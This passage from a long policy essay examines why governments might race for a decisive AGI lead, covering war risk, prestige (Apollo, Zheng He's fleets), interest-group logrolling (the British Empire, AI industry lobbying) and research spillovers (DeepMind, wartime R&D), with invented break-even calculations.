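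A leader can protect its data centres, threaten retaliation or reassure its rivals, but Mueller warns that these policies can interfere with one another. Protection costs money and slows research. Sharing technology may calm a rival but also make it better able to attack. He sees fewer drawbacks in spare capacity and better ways to trace attacks, because neither threatens anyone. Frelinger and Mueller similarly recommend making the AI industry more resilient, however fast AI progresses.

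Mueller also advises a leader not to exaggerate what AGI could do in war. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI, a rival has no need to strike first, but it may do so anyway if it believes the exaggerated claims. Claims that a few months' lead will bring military dominance help win support at home, but they also give foreign governments a reason to attack, so they add to $R$ even if false.

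### Could speed make the world safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view in her chapter of the same collection. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments know something important is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got or what those rivals intend, and so may assume the worst. Kreps compares this to 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A quicker route to AGI would shorten the dangerous period.

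She also expects AGI itself to help, because a government could use it to predict how a blockade or sanctions would affect other countries and how their leaders would interpret each move. If rivals tested their plans with similar systems, they might reach similar conclusions about which actions would lead to war. She accepts that governments might trust the systems too much and that errors might build up over several steps of a decision, and she wants armed forces to start testing for such failures early.

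Kreps's case for speed depends heavily on her forecast. In 2025 she assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would be a long time to live with this uncertainty. Brundage, in the same collection, expected that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task that people do on a computer, and do it better and more cheaply. If he is closer to right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, so hurrying would save little time and leave less for precautions.

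Kreps also assumes that rivals can see roughly how fast each other's AI is improving, for example from published tests and the size of data centres. This could prevent a war that starts from a mistaken guess about a rival's progress. But in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, knowing more about each other's capabilities raises the danger of an accident, because a team that can see it is narrowly behind knows exactly which precautions to drop.

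A country pursuing a decisive lead is unlikely to offer this openness. Kreps wants governments to treat AGI as shared infrastructure instead of a secret weapon, but she admits that a government betting on a temporary advantage may prefer to hide its progress. Its rivals would then face faster change without knowing any more about what it was doing.

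## Prestige and private interests as motives

A government may keep pursuing a decisive lead even when the pursuit fails the break-even calculation, because its leaders have motives that the calculation leaves out. They may want the prestige of ranking first, or the groups they depend on may collect most of the gains while everyone shares the costs. Either motive can exist alongside a genuine fear of a rival, and leaders have good reason to describe both as fear.

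### Why a high price can be an attraction

In 1899 the economist Thorstein Veblen described "conspicuous consumption", which means buying expensive things to be seen buying them. A Veblen good is one that buyers want more as its price rises, even though something cheaper would do the same job. In *The Price of Prestige* (2018), the political scientist Lilach Gilady argues that countries also engage in conspicuous consumption. Her examples include showy space programmes, weapons that a country neither needs nor can maintain, and foreign aid that does little for the recipients. She also describes a fighter plane whose low price put buyers off.

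A high cost makes a purchase impressive because few others will pay it. Suppose a space mission costs a rich country 10 units and a poor one 40, and the admiration it earns is worth 25. Only the rich country will fly, so flying proves that it is rich. If better technology cut the costs to 5 and 20, the mission would be worthwhile for both countries, and flying would no longer prove that a country is rich. The rich country would then lose its reason to fly, even though flying had become cheaper.

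In a review for the Independent Institute, Jessica Trisko Darden praises Gilady's account of how United Nations peacekeeping lost prestige as more countries took part. The three largest contributors were Canada, Finland and Austria in 1990, and Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Rwanda by 2018. Money could also explain the change, because the UN pays governments a flat rate per soldier, which is worth more to poor countries. Darden complains, however, that Gilady's theory doesn't explain why some countries chase prestige and others don't, such as why Brazil bought an aircraft carrier and Argentina recently has not.

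AI has some features of a Veblen good, which people value more because it is expensive. When Donald Trump announced the Stargate data-centre project at the White House in January 2025, the headline was its $500 billion price. A large figure also impresses investors and suppliers, so prestige may not be the only reason to publicize it. DeepSeek won admiration for China the same month because its model seemed cheap, so a country can gain prestige in AI through skill as well as spending.

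In the invented example, trading was worth 250 units, winning 540 and failing 120, so the break-even probability of winning was 31 per cent. If winning also brought prestige that the government valued at 100 units, the break-even probability would fall to 25 per cent. But a government that had publicly promised to win would be humiliated if it failed. If that humiliation lowered the value of failing by 60 units, the break-even probability would rise to 33 per cent, even with the prestige of winning included.

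That calculation applies before the leader makes the promise. Afterwards, giving up is humiliating too, so trading is worth only 190 units and the break-even probability falls to 22 per cent. Keeping the promise can therefore be worthwhile, at least for the leader who made it, even if making it was unwise.

### A fleet and a Moon landing

The Yongle emperor of China took the throne from his nephew in 1402, after a civil war. From 1405 he sent enormous fleets, most under the admiral Zheng He, to South-East Asia, India, Arabia and East Africa. The first carried about 26,000 soldiers, far more than trade required, to ports that Chinese merchants already knew. As many as 48 states acknowledged the emperor as their superior. The fleets brought back giraffes, which the court declared to be *qilin*, mythical animals said to appear when a great ruler is on the throne.

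China's main military threat at the time was nomads to the north, against whom ships were useless. The voyages make more sense as a usurper's way of winning recognition. His son, who had inherited the throne legitimately, cancelled them, and only one more fleet sailed. The evidence for this motive is circumstantial, though, because the court's records of the voyages have not survived.

Historians know much more about why President John F. Kennedy decided to send Americans to the Moon. Yuri Gagarin, a Soviet pilot, became the first person in space on 12 April 1961. In polls that US officials sent to the White House that October, 78 per cent of Britons thought the Soviet Union led in space and 7 per cent thought the United States did. NASA's administrator James Webb and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had already advised in May that the United States was behind only in spectacular feats that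 bring prestige, not in science, commerce or military uses. Kennedy asked about less ambitious projects, such as a laboratory in space, but NASA told him that only a landing offered a sure chance of beating the Soviets. He wanted the cheapest convincing win, so he does not quite fit Veblen's account of buyers who value goods partly for their high price.

On 21 November 1962 President Kennedy recorded a meeting with his advisers about whether another $400 million or so could bring the Moon landing forward by six months. In the *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, NASA administrator James Webb calls the landing one of NASA's top priorities, and Kennedy insists that it is *the* top priority. He tells Webb, "I'm not that interested in space", and says that weather satellites and space science can wait, but that coming second to the Moon by six months would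 be very serious.

Webb proposed aiming for preeminence in space as a whole. Kennedy replied that the government had been claiming preeminence for five years and nobody believed it. He mentioned a $125 million scientific instrument at Stanford University that was supposed to be the best in the world, but his advisers had to remind him that it was a particle accelerator. He said that it was wonderful, but that nobody knew anything about it.

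Defence was another of Kennedy's motives. He said at the same meeting that space would not get such priority "except for the defense implications", before adding that the Soviet Union had made it "a test of the system". But NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* says that nobody had solid evidence of a Soviet lunar programme at the time, and that the Soviets had not yet committed to a landing. Kennedy also twice offered to make the trip a joint mission, in June 1961, ten days after announcing the goal, and in September 1963. He would hardly have done so if he had expected the Moon to give the Soviet Union a military advantage.

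By September 1963, Kennedy doubted that prestige alone would persuade the people who had to pay for the Moon program. In a recording from that month that the JFK Library (2011) released, he asks why the country should spend so much to put a man on the Moon. He tells Webb that they need to find a military use for the spending, because otherwise "it does look like a stunt".

The polls suggest he was right to worry. *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) reports that throughout the 1960s, between 45 and 60 per cent of Americans thought the government was spending too much on space. A majority said Apollo was worth its cost only in July 1969, the month of the first landing, and that majority was just 53 per cent. In a 1967 Harris poll cited by HuffPost, 54 per cent said it wasn't worth $4 billion a year. The New Atlantis warns that pollsters worded their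 questions inconsistently, but it reports a similar result from April 1970, after two successful landings, when 56 per cent said Apollo wasn't worth the cost and 39 per cent said it was. Launius concludes that the government went to the Moon for political reasons, not because the public demanded it.

After the first Moon landing, the government cancelled the last three planned missions, although NASA had already built much of the hardware. This is good evidence that being first was the main goal. The fall in NASA's budget is weaker evidence, because it began in the mid-1960s as the expensive development work was ending.

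A race for AI has no definite finish, as Scott notes in *Beyond the Space Race* (2025). A government that wants prestige could therefore declare victory early, or keep spending as long as a rival's next model might take the lead.

It is also doubtful that prestige brings a country anything useful. In *The Illusion of International Prestige*, the political scientist Jonathan Mercer argues that policymakers judge their country's prestige by their own pride or shame, not by finding out what other governments think, and that other governments discount it anyway. The polls of 1961 show that American officials did sometimes check foreign opinion, and that Soviet successes had changed it. But people who admire a rocket may not change their alliances because of it. If Mercer is right, the 100 units of prestige in the example exist only in the minds of the winning country's leaders, though they would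 still affect what those leaders decide.

### What others must see and what must stay hidden

A government that wants prestige but also wants to keep its discoveries from rivals has to choose between the two for each advance. It gets credit only if it makes the breakthrough public, but then rivals learn that the breakthrough is possible and perhaps roughly how to achieve it.

The Soviet Union partly reconciled prestige with secrecy by announcing its space flights but keeping the name of its chief rocket designer, Sergei Korolev, secret until he died in 1966. American AI companies do something similar when they publish a model's test scores but not its weights. But even scores can help a competitor, as Davidson said of OpenAI's graph for o1. Public boasts also alarm rivals, which is why Mueller advised against exaggerating what AGI could do in war. So a project that devotes part of its effort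 to publicity should have a lower $p$ and a higher $R$ than a secret one with the same budget.

When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it brought prestige to Chinese AI but gave up any lead it had in that model. Laboratories that keep their best models for internal use seem to care more about profit, safety or a lasting lead than about prestige.

This conflict helps distinguish a desire for prestige from a real fear of defeat. Suppose a rival makes two advances of equal military importance, one televised and one detected only by intelligence agencies. A government that fears defeat should respond about equally to both, while one that wants prestige will respond mainly to the first. The comparison should include secret budgets, because a frightened government may also wait for a public shock before asking its legislature for money. Kennedy's indifference to the Stanford accelerator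 and to the American lead in satellites fits the prestige explanation.

### Who paid for the British Empire

The 1962 meeting also shows private interests at work. Webb told Kennedy that McDonnell, which was building the Gemini spacecraft, wanted to spend $25 million a month when NASA had allowed it $16 million. The company had engineers coming free from a fighter project and also hoped to sell the spacecraft to the Air Force. Boeing had offered to put 7,000 people to work on a rocket stage for which NASA had planned 3,900. Webb resisted both companies. He had his own interest, because the goal of preeminence in space would support far more of his agency's programmes than the goal of a single Moon landing. According to NASA, "preeminence in space" became the agency's watchword after he defended the idea in a letter to Kennedy.

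The British Empire is the best-studied case of a national project that may have profited some people but not the country as a whole. The journalist John Hobson argued in 1902 that its main beneficiaries were investors, arms makers and officials. He thought trade with rival industrial nations was worth more to Britain than the tropical territories it was annexing at great expense.

Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback tested such claims in *Mammon and the Pursuit of Empire* (1986), using the accounts of 482 companies. Balachandran (1990) reports their results in a review in *Imperialism*. Until the early 1880s, companies operating in the empire were more profitable in most industries than those at home or in foreign countries. They were less profitable for about the next two decades, then did slightly better than companies at home in the decade before 1912. Only a third to two-fifths of British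 overseas investment went to the empire.

The largest public cost of the British Empire was defence, at just over £1 a year for each person in Britain. Davis and Huttenback calculated that spending at the French and German level would have saved £0.63 of this, or a little over £3 a year for a family of five. Among shareholders in 260 companies, they found that aristocrats, other members of the elite and London businessmen had the strongest preference for imperial companies. Londoners made up 58.5 per cent of the shareholders in imperial companies but only 20.8 per cent in domestic ones (Daunton, 2023, *Who Benefited from the British Empire?*). Davis and Huttenback concluded that the empire transferred income from the middle classes, who paid a disproportionate share of the taxes, to the upper classes.

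Patrick O'Brien, in *The Costs and Benefits of British Imperialism 1846-1914* (1988), similarly argued that for Britain as a whole, massive public spending on the empire was neither necessary nor sufficient for economic growth, and was a costly alternative to reform at home. O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura, in *Balance Sheets for the Acquisition, Retention and Loss of European Empires Overseas* (1998), found that trade, migration and investment linked every European economy for which they had data far more closely to the rest of the world than to its own colonies. They accepted that certain regions, industries and politically powerful groups in Britain and the Netherlands had made tangible gains.

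In *The British Empire, 1870-1914* (1993), Avner Offer criticised how Davis and Huttenback calculated private returns from company accounts, and argued that British defence costs compared well with those of France and Germany. Such comparisons are difficult partly because France and Germany conscripted their soldiers, and budgets leave out what conscripts could have earned elsewhere.

Offer also thought that the unequal burden within the empire fitted an economic theory of alliances. Suppose a naval squadron costs £10 million and is worth £12 million to Britain and £3 million to Canada. Britain will buy it even if Canada pays nothing. Canada gets a free ride, but Britain is still £2 million better off. Britain's large share of the bill therefore does not prove that the empire was a bad bargain.

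The people who profited from the empire also did not necessarily make its policy. Davis and Huttenback themselves found that the British government did not adjust its spending to help businessmen in the empire. According to Balachandran, they reached no useful conclusion about whether members of Parliament voted in their own interests. Daunton thinks it is too simple to say the empire was run for investors in southern England, and gives Indian tariffs as an example. The government in India raised import duties in 1859 to pay for suppressing a revolt. Cotton manufacturers in Lancashire, in northern England, got them reduced in 1862 and abolished in 1882, partly because Lancashire's votes mattered in elections.

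These accounts also leave out most of what the colonies paid. The Indian politician Dadabhai Naoroji estimated that £30 million a year drained from India to Britain, and Daunton agrees with him that India paid for the British troops stationed there and for Indian troops sent to fight elsewhere. When other countries bear much of a policy's cost, it can look like a modest loss, or even a bargain, to the country that chooses it.

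### How groups trade support

A small group that profits from a policy still has to get the government to adopt it. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder explains how several such groups can succeed through logrolling, in which each supports the others' projects in return for support for its own.

Suppose a country has ten groups of equal size that share all costs equally. One group wants a policy that would bring it 30 units and cost the country 50. Its share of the cost is 5, so it gains 25 while each of the others loses 5. If three groups each want a policy like this and combine to get all three, each of them gains 15 and each of the other seven loses 15. Together the policies cost the country 60 units more than they bring in. If they also provoke foreign enemies at a further cost of 100, each of the three groups still gains 5, and each of the others loses 25.

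Snyder's example is Germany before the First World War. Landowners wanted tariffs on imported grain, which hurt Russia, while heavy industry and the navy wanted a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain. Each side supported the other's policy, and together they gave Germany two powerful enemies, though neither intended this. Such coalitions justify their policies with what Snyder calls myths, such as the claim that attacking is the only way to be safe. Leaders may come to believe these myths. Snyder expects the problem to be worst where a few organised groups dominate politics, and milder in democracies, where voters harmed by these policies can remove the government.

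### Who gains from the AI race

Several groups could form a coalition of this kind around AI. Developers want fewer rules, investors want returns on their data centres, government agencies want larger budgets, and politicians want campaign money and a foreign rival to oppose. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted works. It warned that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers had unlimited access to data and American companies did not. That August, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political fund, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation.

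Government contracts are a much smaller incentive for AI companies than they were for Boeing. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Their combined maximum value is about 0.1 per cent of what the four largest technology companies plan to invest in 2026. These companies are mostly spending their shareholders' and lenders' money, so they have a stronger reason than a government contractor to avoid waste.

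The public could end up paying for some of the companies' AI infrastructure. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee loans for it, then withdrew the suggestion after an outcry. If revenue falls short while companies are tied to long contracts, a government could justify a rescue as necessary to beat China, and lenders would benefit. Everyone also shares the added risk of accident and war, which is probably the largest burden the companies place on others.

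But these groups don't all want the same thing. Export controls hold back American developers' Chinese competitors but reduce Nvidia's sales. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that China would win the AI race, and blamed excessive regulation in the West. He soon added that it was vital for America to win by racing ahead and attracting developers worldwide, which would mean selling them Nvidia's chips. Others cited the same race as a reason to stop those sales. The coalition is also sometimes defeated. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, which fits Snyder's view that democracies can restrain organised interests.

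Companies' choices when protecting the national lead would cost them money help distinguish a real fear of defeat from a desire for private gain. A company that mainly wants the profits of a race will support only profitable measures, while one that fears a Chinese victory should also support strict security, limits on its own sales, and even a public project led by a competitor. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-owned companies, reportedly giving up hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. This is some evidence that it fears a Chinese victory, although the ban also made it harder for Chinese competitors to distil its models.

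### What leaders say about winning

Kennedy's speeches about space were much more romantic than what he told Webb in private, and the transcript of their 1962 meeting came out only in 2001. Today's leaders may also have motives they don't mention in public. Their public statements are useful mainly as evidence of what they think will persuade an audience.

Three of Trump's senior officials wrote in the introduction to the July 2025 AI action plan that America must win the AI race "just like we won the space race". They also gave practical reasons, saying that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. That February, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

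By September 2026 the claims had become more sweeping. Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins" (Elgan, 2026, *Let’s compete with China on AI social impact*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, warned of specific dangers, including better Chinese weapons and cyberattacks on American industry. Elgan thinks all three are wrong and complains that Trump and his allies cite competition with China to reject regulation.

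Coons's statement is the easiest to connect with a fear of defeat, because someone could check whether a given Chinese advance would lead to the harms he lists. Trump's could express fear, pride or both. Bessent's amounts to saying that $T$, the value of investing and trading, would be close to zero if China took the lead. A government that believed this would be reluctant to sell China anything that might help it catch up. But in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. This suggests that the administration was willing to give up some of the lead for money, though it doesn't prove that the fear is false, since supporters of the sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware.

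Chinese leaders talk less about winning. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that China must recognise where it lags, redouble its efforts and keep the initiative in AI, according to the official account. He emphasised self-reliance and practical uses. In July, Premier Li Qiang warned in Shanghai that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation.

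This doesn't mean that China is willing to slow down. According to *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026), written on the eve of a meeting between Trump and Xi that September, Beijing's position was that Americans could slow down their systems if they feared losing control of them, but China would not slow its own. Rapley compares the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon. Since China is behind in the most advanced models, its leaders would have reason to play down a race for superintelligence and call for sharing even if they badly wanted to win. Their calls for cooperation would be more convincing if they continued after China had taken the lead.

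## Spillovers as a motive

A project that never gains a decisive lead may still be worth its cost because of spillovers. A company's research unit can lose money every year while its discoveries save the parent company more than the unit loses. A national programme can leave the home economy with skills and products that people use for decades. But rivals benefit from spillovers too, so the openness that helps a project pay for itself also makes a decisive lead harder to get.

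In the invented example, the break-even probability was 31 per cent before counting the added risk. Spillovers worth 30 units, which the actor receives whether it wins or fails, lower it to 24 per cent. But if the actor could get the same 30 units from ordinary research while it invested and traded, $T$ would also rise by 30, and the break-even probability would return to 31 per cent. If ordinary research brought 45 units, the break-even probability would be 35 per cent, and pursuit would be harder to justify than if there were no spillovers.

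### What Alphabet got from DeepMind

Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for £400 million. DeepMind's accounts show losses of £302 million in 2017, £470 million in 2018 and £477 million in 2019. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also cancelled £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed to the group. In 2020 DeepMind reported a profit of £44 million, as its annual revenue tripled to £826 million. But that revenue came from other Alphabet companies, so the profit depended on how much Alphabet chose to pay its own subsidiary.

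A more useful measure is what those other companies saved or earned. In 2016 Google said that DeepMind's software had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by up to 40 per cent. DeepMind's speech research made Google's voice assistant sound more natural. In 2025 DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests algorithms, had found a scheduling method that freed 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing capacity. If half of the $205 billion that Google may invest in 2026 goes on computing equipment, getting 0.7 per cent more out of that equipment would be worth about $700 million, more than DeepMind lost in its worst year.

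Alphabet's largest return from DeepMind is probably Gemini, the family of models that Google uses in its search engine and sells through its cloud business. Alphabet merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, in 2023, and the combined unit builds these models. Nobody can say how much of the income from Gemini to credit to DeepMind's early losses, because Google Brain might have built something similar alone. Alphabet could also afford to wait for a return, since DeepMind's loss in 2019 was less than 2 per cent of Alphabet's profit that year.

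Alphabet got all this without a decisive lead, and its competitors also benefited a good deal. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. All eight researchers later left Google. By April 2025, according to the *Financial Times*, Google DeepMind was holding back its most strategic papers on generative AI for six months. Such a delay protects a short lead but may deter scientists who want to publish.

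Apple instead agreed in January 2026 to base new versions of its assistant Siri on Google's Gemini, reportedly for about $1 billion a year. A company that mainly wants good AI in its products can buy it from a competitor, though it then depends on that competitor's prices and willingness to keep selling.

### Did Apollo make America more productive?

Advocates of a new national programme often cite the Moon landing as a race that paid for itself. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) tests that claim. NASA gave contracts to companies that were already good at the relevant technology, and those companies might have grown anyway. Kantor and Whalley therefore used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to identify the skills a space programme needed, and American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties already had them. They then compared the growth of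 those local industries from 1947 to 1992 with that of other industries and places.

In the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor explained that the industries that were ready for the space race grew by 35 to 50 per cent relative to the others. But other industries in the same counties did not benefit measurably, and neither did neighbouring counties. The contractors hired more people and produced more without becoming more productive. The effects were no larger in the late 1980s than in the 1960s, so it is hard to argue that the benefits just needed more time to appear.

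Each dollar of NASA spending raised local output by about 30 cents, compared with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general, according to Florida State University (2026). Kantor and Whalley (2023) had estimated $1.60 in an earlier draft, which makes Apollo look much better than the published estimate does. Even in that draft, they found no local productivity spillovers.

Kantor thinks this is because NASA combined existing ideas in a hurry and added little new knowledge. Staffing figures fit that explanation. In 1965, private contractors employed 90 per cent of the people working for NASA, and universities only 1.7 per cent.

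However, comparing places misses some of the benefit when knowledge spreads between them. If an engineer in Ohio learns from a Californian contractor's published work, for example, both states gain. The study also covers only manufacturing and leaves out NASA's own laboratories and its grants to universities.

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, avoid this problem by looking at the country as a whole. They selected major postwar changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies that Congress had not made in response to the state of the economy, and followed productivity for 15 years after each change. An increase in non-defence research that raised the government's stock of research by 1 per cent made American businesses about 0.2 per cent more productive in the long run. Most of the gain took more than eight years to appear.

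Part of that gain came from schools, roads and other public works that state and local governments built in the same years. To isolate the effect of research, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that 1 per cent more non-defence research directly raises output by about 0.06 per cent. The stock of such research has averaged 3.9 per cent of GDP, so 1 per cent more of it costs 0.039 per cent of GDP. Dividing 0.06 by 0.039 gives about $1.50 of extra output a year for each dollar of research, for as long as the research stays useful. Their full range is $1.40 to $2.10.

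They also ran their analysis using only the changes in NASA's budget, and productivity still rose by about 0.2 per cent, though more slowly. This conflicts with Kantor and Whalley's finding, but both could be right if knowledge from Apollo spread across the whole country instead of staying near the contractors, or if most of it came from NASA's laboratories and universities. However, the space race happened only once, and something else in the same decades may have caused the national rise in productivity. If the knowledge did spread that evenly across America, much of it probably spread abroad as well, which would not help a country keep a lead.

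### What wartime research left behind

The Second World War offers stronger evidence that a crash programme can change a country's economy. From 1940 to 1945, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,200 research contracts worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the peak, the government paid for the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, compared combinations of county and technology that had received a lot of wartime research funding with others that had received none. Patenting in the two groups had followed similar trends before the war, but by 1970 the most heavily funded combinations were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than the unfunded ones. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the centre of wartime radar research, electronics patenting fell after the war but by 1960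 had reached ten times its pre-war level.

Gross and Sampat think this growth occurred because the wartime laboratories attracted companies and inventors, who then attracted others. Later government money does not explain it, and neither do new patents from the wartime contractors. Some of the growth may have come at the expense of other American counties. But in the technologies that had received the most wartime money, patenting in the United States as a whole also rose over 50 per cent more than in Britain and France.

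Gross and Sampat's study is the best evidence here that a large research programme can give a country an advantage lasting decades, even if the country doesn't keep everything secret. People learn most easily from those who work nearby, so the home country gets more of the benefit. But Britain and France were also recovering from the war, and patents measure invention, not income. Gross and Sampat warn that the effects may be specific to that period, because the American research system was small then and knowledge now spreads more easily between countries.

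Which wartime programme one copies also matters. Gross and Sampat note in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that people who call for a repeat of the wartime effort usually cite the Manhattan Project, but the atomic bomb was only one of dozens of projects. Others led to radar, mass-produced penicillin and advances in electronic computing, which civilians could use as soon as the war ended.

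### Defence research and the price of secrecy

A government pursuing a decisive lead would probably run its programme more like defence research than like medical research. Economists disagree about how much defence research helps the rest of the economy.

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) studied industries across rich countries and individual companies in France. Because governments may favour industries that are already doing well, the study relied on changes in research funding predicted by defence spending. When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10 per cent, companies raised their own research spending by 5 to 6 per cent instead of cutting it, and productivity rose as well. Companies in the same industry abroad also did more research, so some of the benefit went to other countries, potentially including rivals.

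Fieldhouse and Mertens find a much smaller effect. In their data, more defence research raises productivity for a few years, but there is no sign of a lasting gain within 15 years. Companies do more research of their own at first and later cut back. In *The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending*, however, Antolin-Diaz and Surico (2025) conclude from 125 years of American data that military spending has large and lasting effects on output because more of it goes to research. According to the Economics Observatory's *Can defence spending boost growth and productivity in the UK?*, they estimate that each extra pound of military spending adds more than a pound to GDP after six years, and that the effect doubles after 15.

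These studies measure slightly different things. Antolin-Diaz and Surico look at all military spending over a period that includes both world wars, while Fieldhouse and Mertens look only at research budgets since 1948. Moretti and colleagues follow particular industries, where an effect is easier to see than in a whole economy. Fieldhouse and Mertens call their defence estimates very imprecise, so they have not shown that the benefits are zero.

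They think secrecy is one likely reason for the weak result, because businesses cannot build on research they cannot see. Another possible reason is that defence money goes to different work. Up to 66 cents of each extra dollar in defence research budgets goes on developing products, while up to 32 cents of each extra dollar in other research budgets goes on basic research, which other people can use in more ways.

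A separate study by Gross helps isolate the effect of secrecy. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered about 11,000 applicants to keep their inventions secret, mostly in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The orders kept the technology out of public view, but they also held back commercial use and later inventions. Companies patented less in the affected fields until at least 1960, although the government had lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended. Secrecy can therefore protect a lead, but it can also hold back the country's own inventors, possibly long after the secrets come out.

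### What the AI boom adds at home

The American government could hope for similar benefits from today's AI boom, even though companies are paying for most of it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the data-centre boom. He found that spending on construction and equipment has raised American GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, or roughly $100 billion a year. The gain is small because companies import most of what they install, and a chip made in Taiwan adds to Taiwan's output. Rising share prices have also made American shareholders more willing to spend. Together, the investment and the shareholders' extra spending have raised GDP by about 0.6 per cent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points, but much of this benefit could disappear if share prices fell.

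For comparison, the four largest companies alone have raised their annual capital spending by nearly $500 billion in two years, or about 1.5 per cent of GDP. Only about a fifth as much shows up as extra American output. Imports are not the only reason, since some of the data centres are abroad. The American economy was also already near full employment, so the extra demand has pushed up interest rates and discouraged other investment, such as housing. The true effect may be somewhat larger than Furman's estimate, because the Federal Reserve's model tends to produce small responses, as Furman explains in *What If?*

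Most of this is not a research spillover, because any building boom of the same size would create jobs for a while. The AI boom can also hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, reports that demand from AI companies has raised memory chip prices and that the increase is now reaching buyers of consumer electronics.

The lasting benefit would come from higher productivity. Furman leaves this out of his estimate and calls the signs of it so far "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) largely agree in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, noting that most companies still use AI lightly or not at all and that the recent rise in productivity growth probably has older causes.

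The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson is more optimistic. A new technology can lower measured productivity at first, because companies spend time and money on training and reorganisation before they see results. Productivity then rises, forming a J-shaped curve. In *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) reports Brynjolfsson's view that the United States reached the rising part of the curve in 2025, when productivity growth roughly doubled. The Federal Reserve's economists, who did most of their work a few months later, attribute the recent growth mainly to other causes.

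AI is improving so quickly that its small effect on productivity so far is a poor guide to the next few years. But any gains will come from using AI, so foreign customers will share in them, and American companies can't get them from a model that a laboratory doesn't release.

### Could a country buy the same benefits without a race?

If a government's main reason for racing is the benefit to its economy, it should compare the race with open research that costs the same. In the earlier invented example, suppose that a secret project has a 35 per cent chance of winning and brings spillovers worth 10 units. An open project brings 60 units but has only a 20 per cent chance, because rivals learn from it too. The government could also pay for the same open research while trading normally and shutting nobody out. Before counting the risk of accident and war, the plans compare like this:

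| Plan | Expected value without spillovers | Spillovers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret pursuit | 267 | 10 | 277 |
| Open pursuit | 204 | 60 | 264 |
| Open research and trade | 250 | 60 | 310 |
| Trade alone | 250 | 0 | 250 |

Open research with trade is better than either kind of pursuit, because it brings the same knowledge as the open pursuit without the lost trade. Both kinds of pursuit are better than trade alone, so a government that compared only those rows would race. The secret project does better than the open one only because it is more likely to win, so its supporters have to defend it on that basis and not on its benefits to industry.

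The example assumes that research is just as productive without a rival. Engineers may work harder or accept more risk when they have someone to beat. A programme with a clear goal may also get agencies and companies to cooperate when they otherwise would not. If so, the race would create some of the 60 units. The evidence from Apollo doesn't suggest a large effect, since the contractors did not become more productive. Wartime research is a better example, because Gross and Sampat think part of its success came from close cooperation between scientists, manufacturers and soldiers.

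### Does only a race get the money?

Supporters of a race reply that no legislature would pay for open research on this scale. NASA's share of federal spending rose from 0.9 per cent in 1961 to 4.4 per cent in 1966, then fell to 1.9 per cent by 1970, once the United States had won the race to the Moon. After the Second World War, politicians argued for five years about how to fund civilian science before creating the National Science Foundation, and then gave it a small budget. Fieldhouse and Mertens conclude that the United States still spends far too little on non-defence research, so high returns have evidently not persuaded Congress to spend more.

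If nobody will pay for open research without a race, the alternative to pursuit is the last row of the table, which looks worse than either kind of pursuit. But open research doesn't need the whole budget to compete, since in the example it matches the secret project by bringing only 27 of its 60 units.

Governments sometimes pay for research without a foreign enemy. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, between 1998 and 2003. AI can also attract enormous sums without a national race because it has private investors, which Apollo lacked. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection that the AI build-out will average 3.63 per cent of American GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. NASA's budget peaked at a little over 0.7 per cent. Some of the private money for AI may come from companies racing each other. Most of it will buy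 buildings and equipment, so it can't replace public spending on basic research.

A race also doesn't have to be secret. Apollo was openly a race, yet NASA has long run programmes to help businesses use its technology. A government could use fear of a rival to win a budget and then publish most of the results. But voters who have paid to beat a rival may not want to share anything with it. Since 2011, Congress has barred NASA from using its funds to cooperate directly with China without special permission.

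## Whether a smaller lead would do

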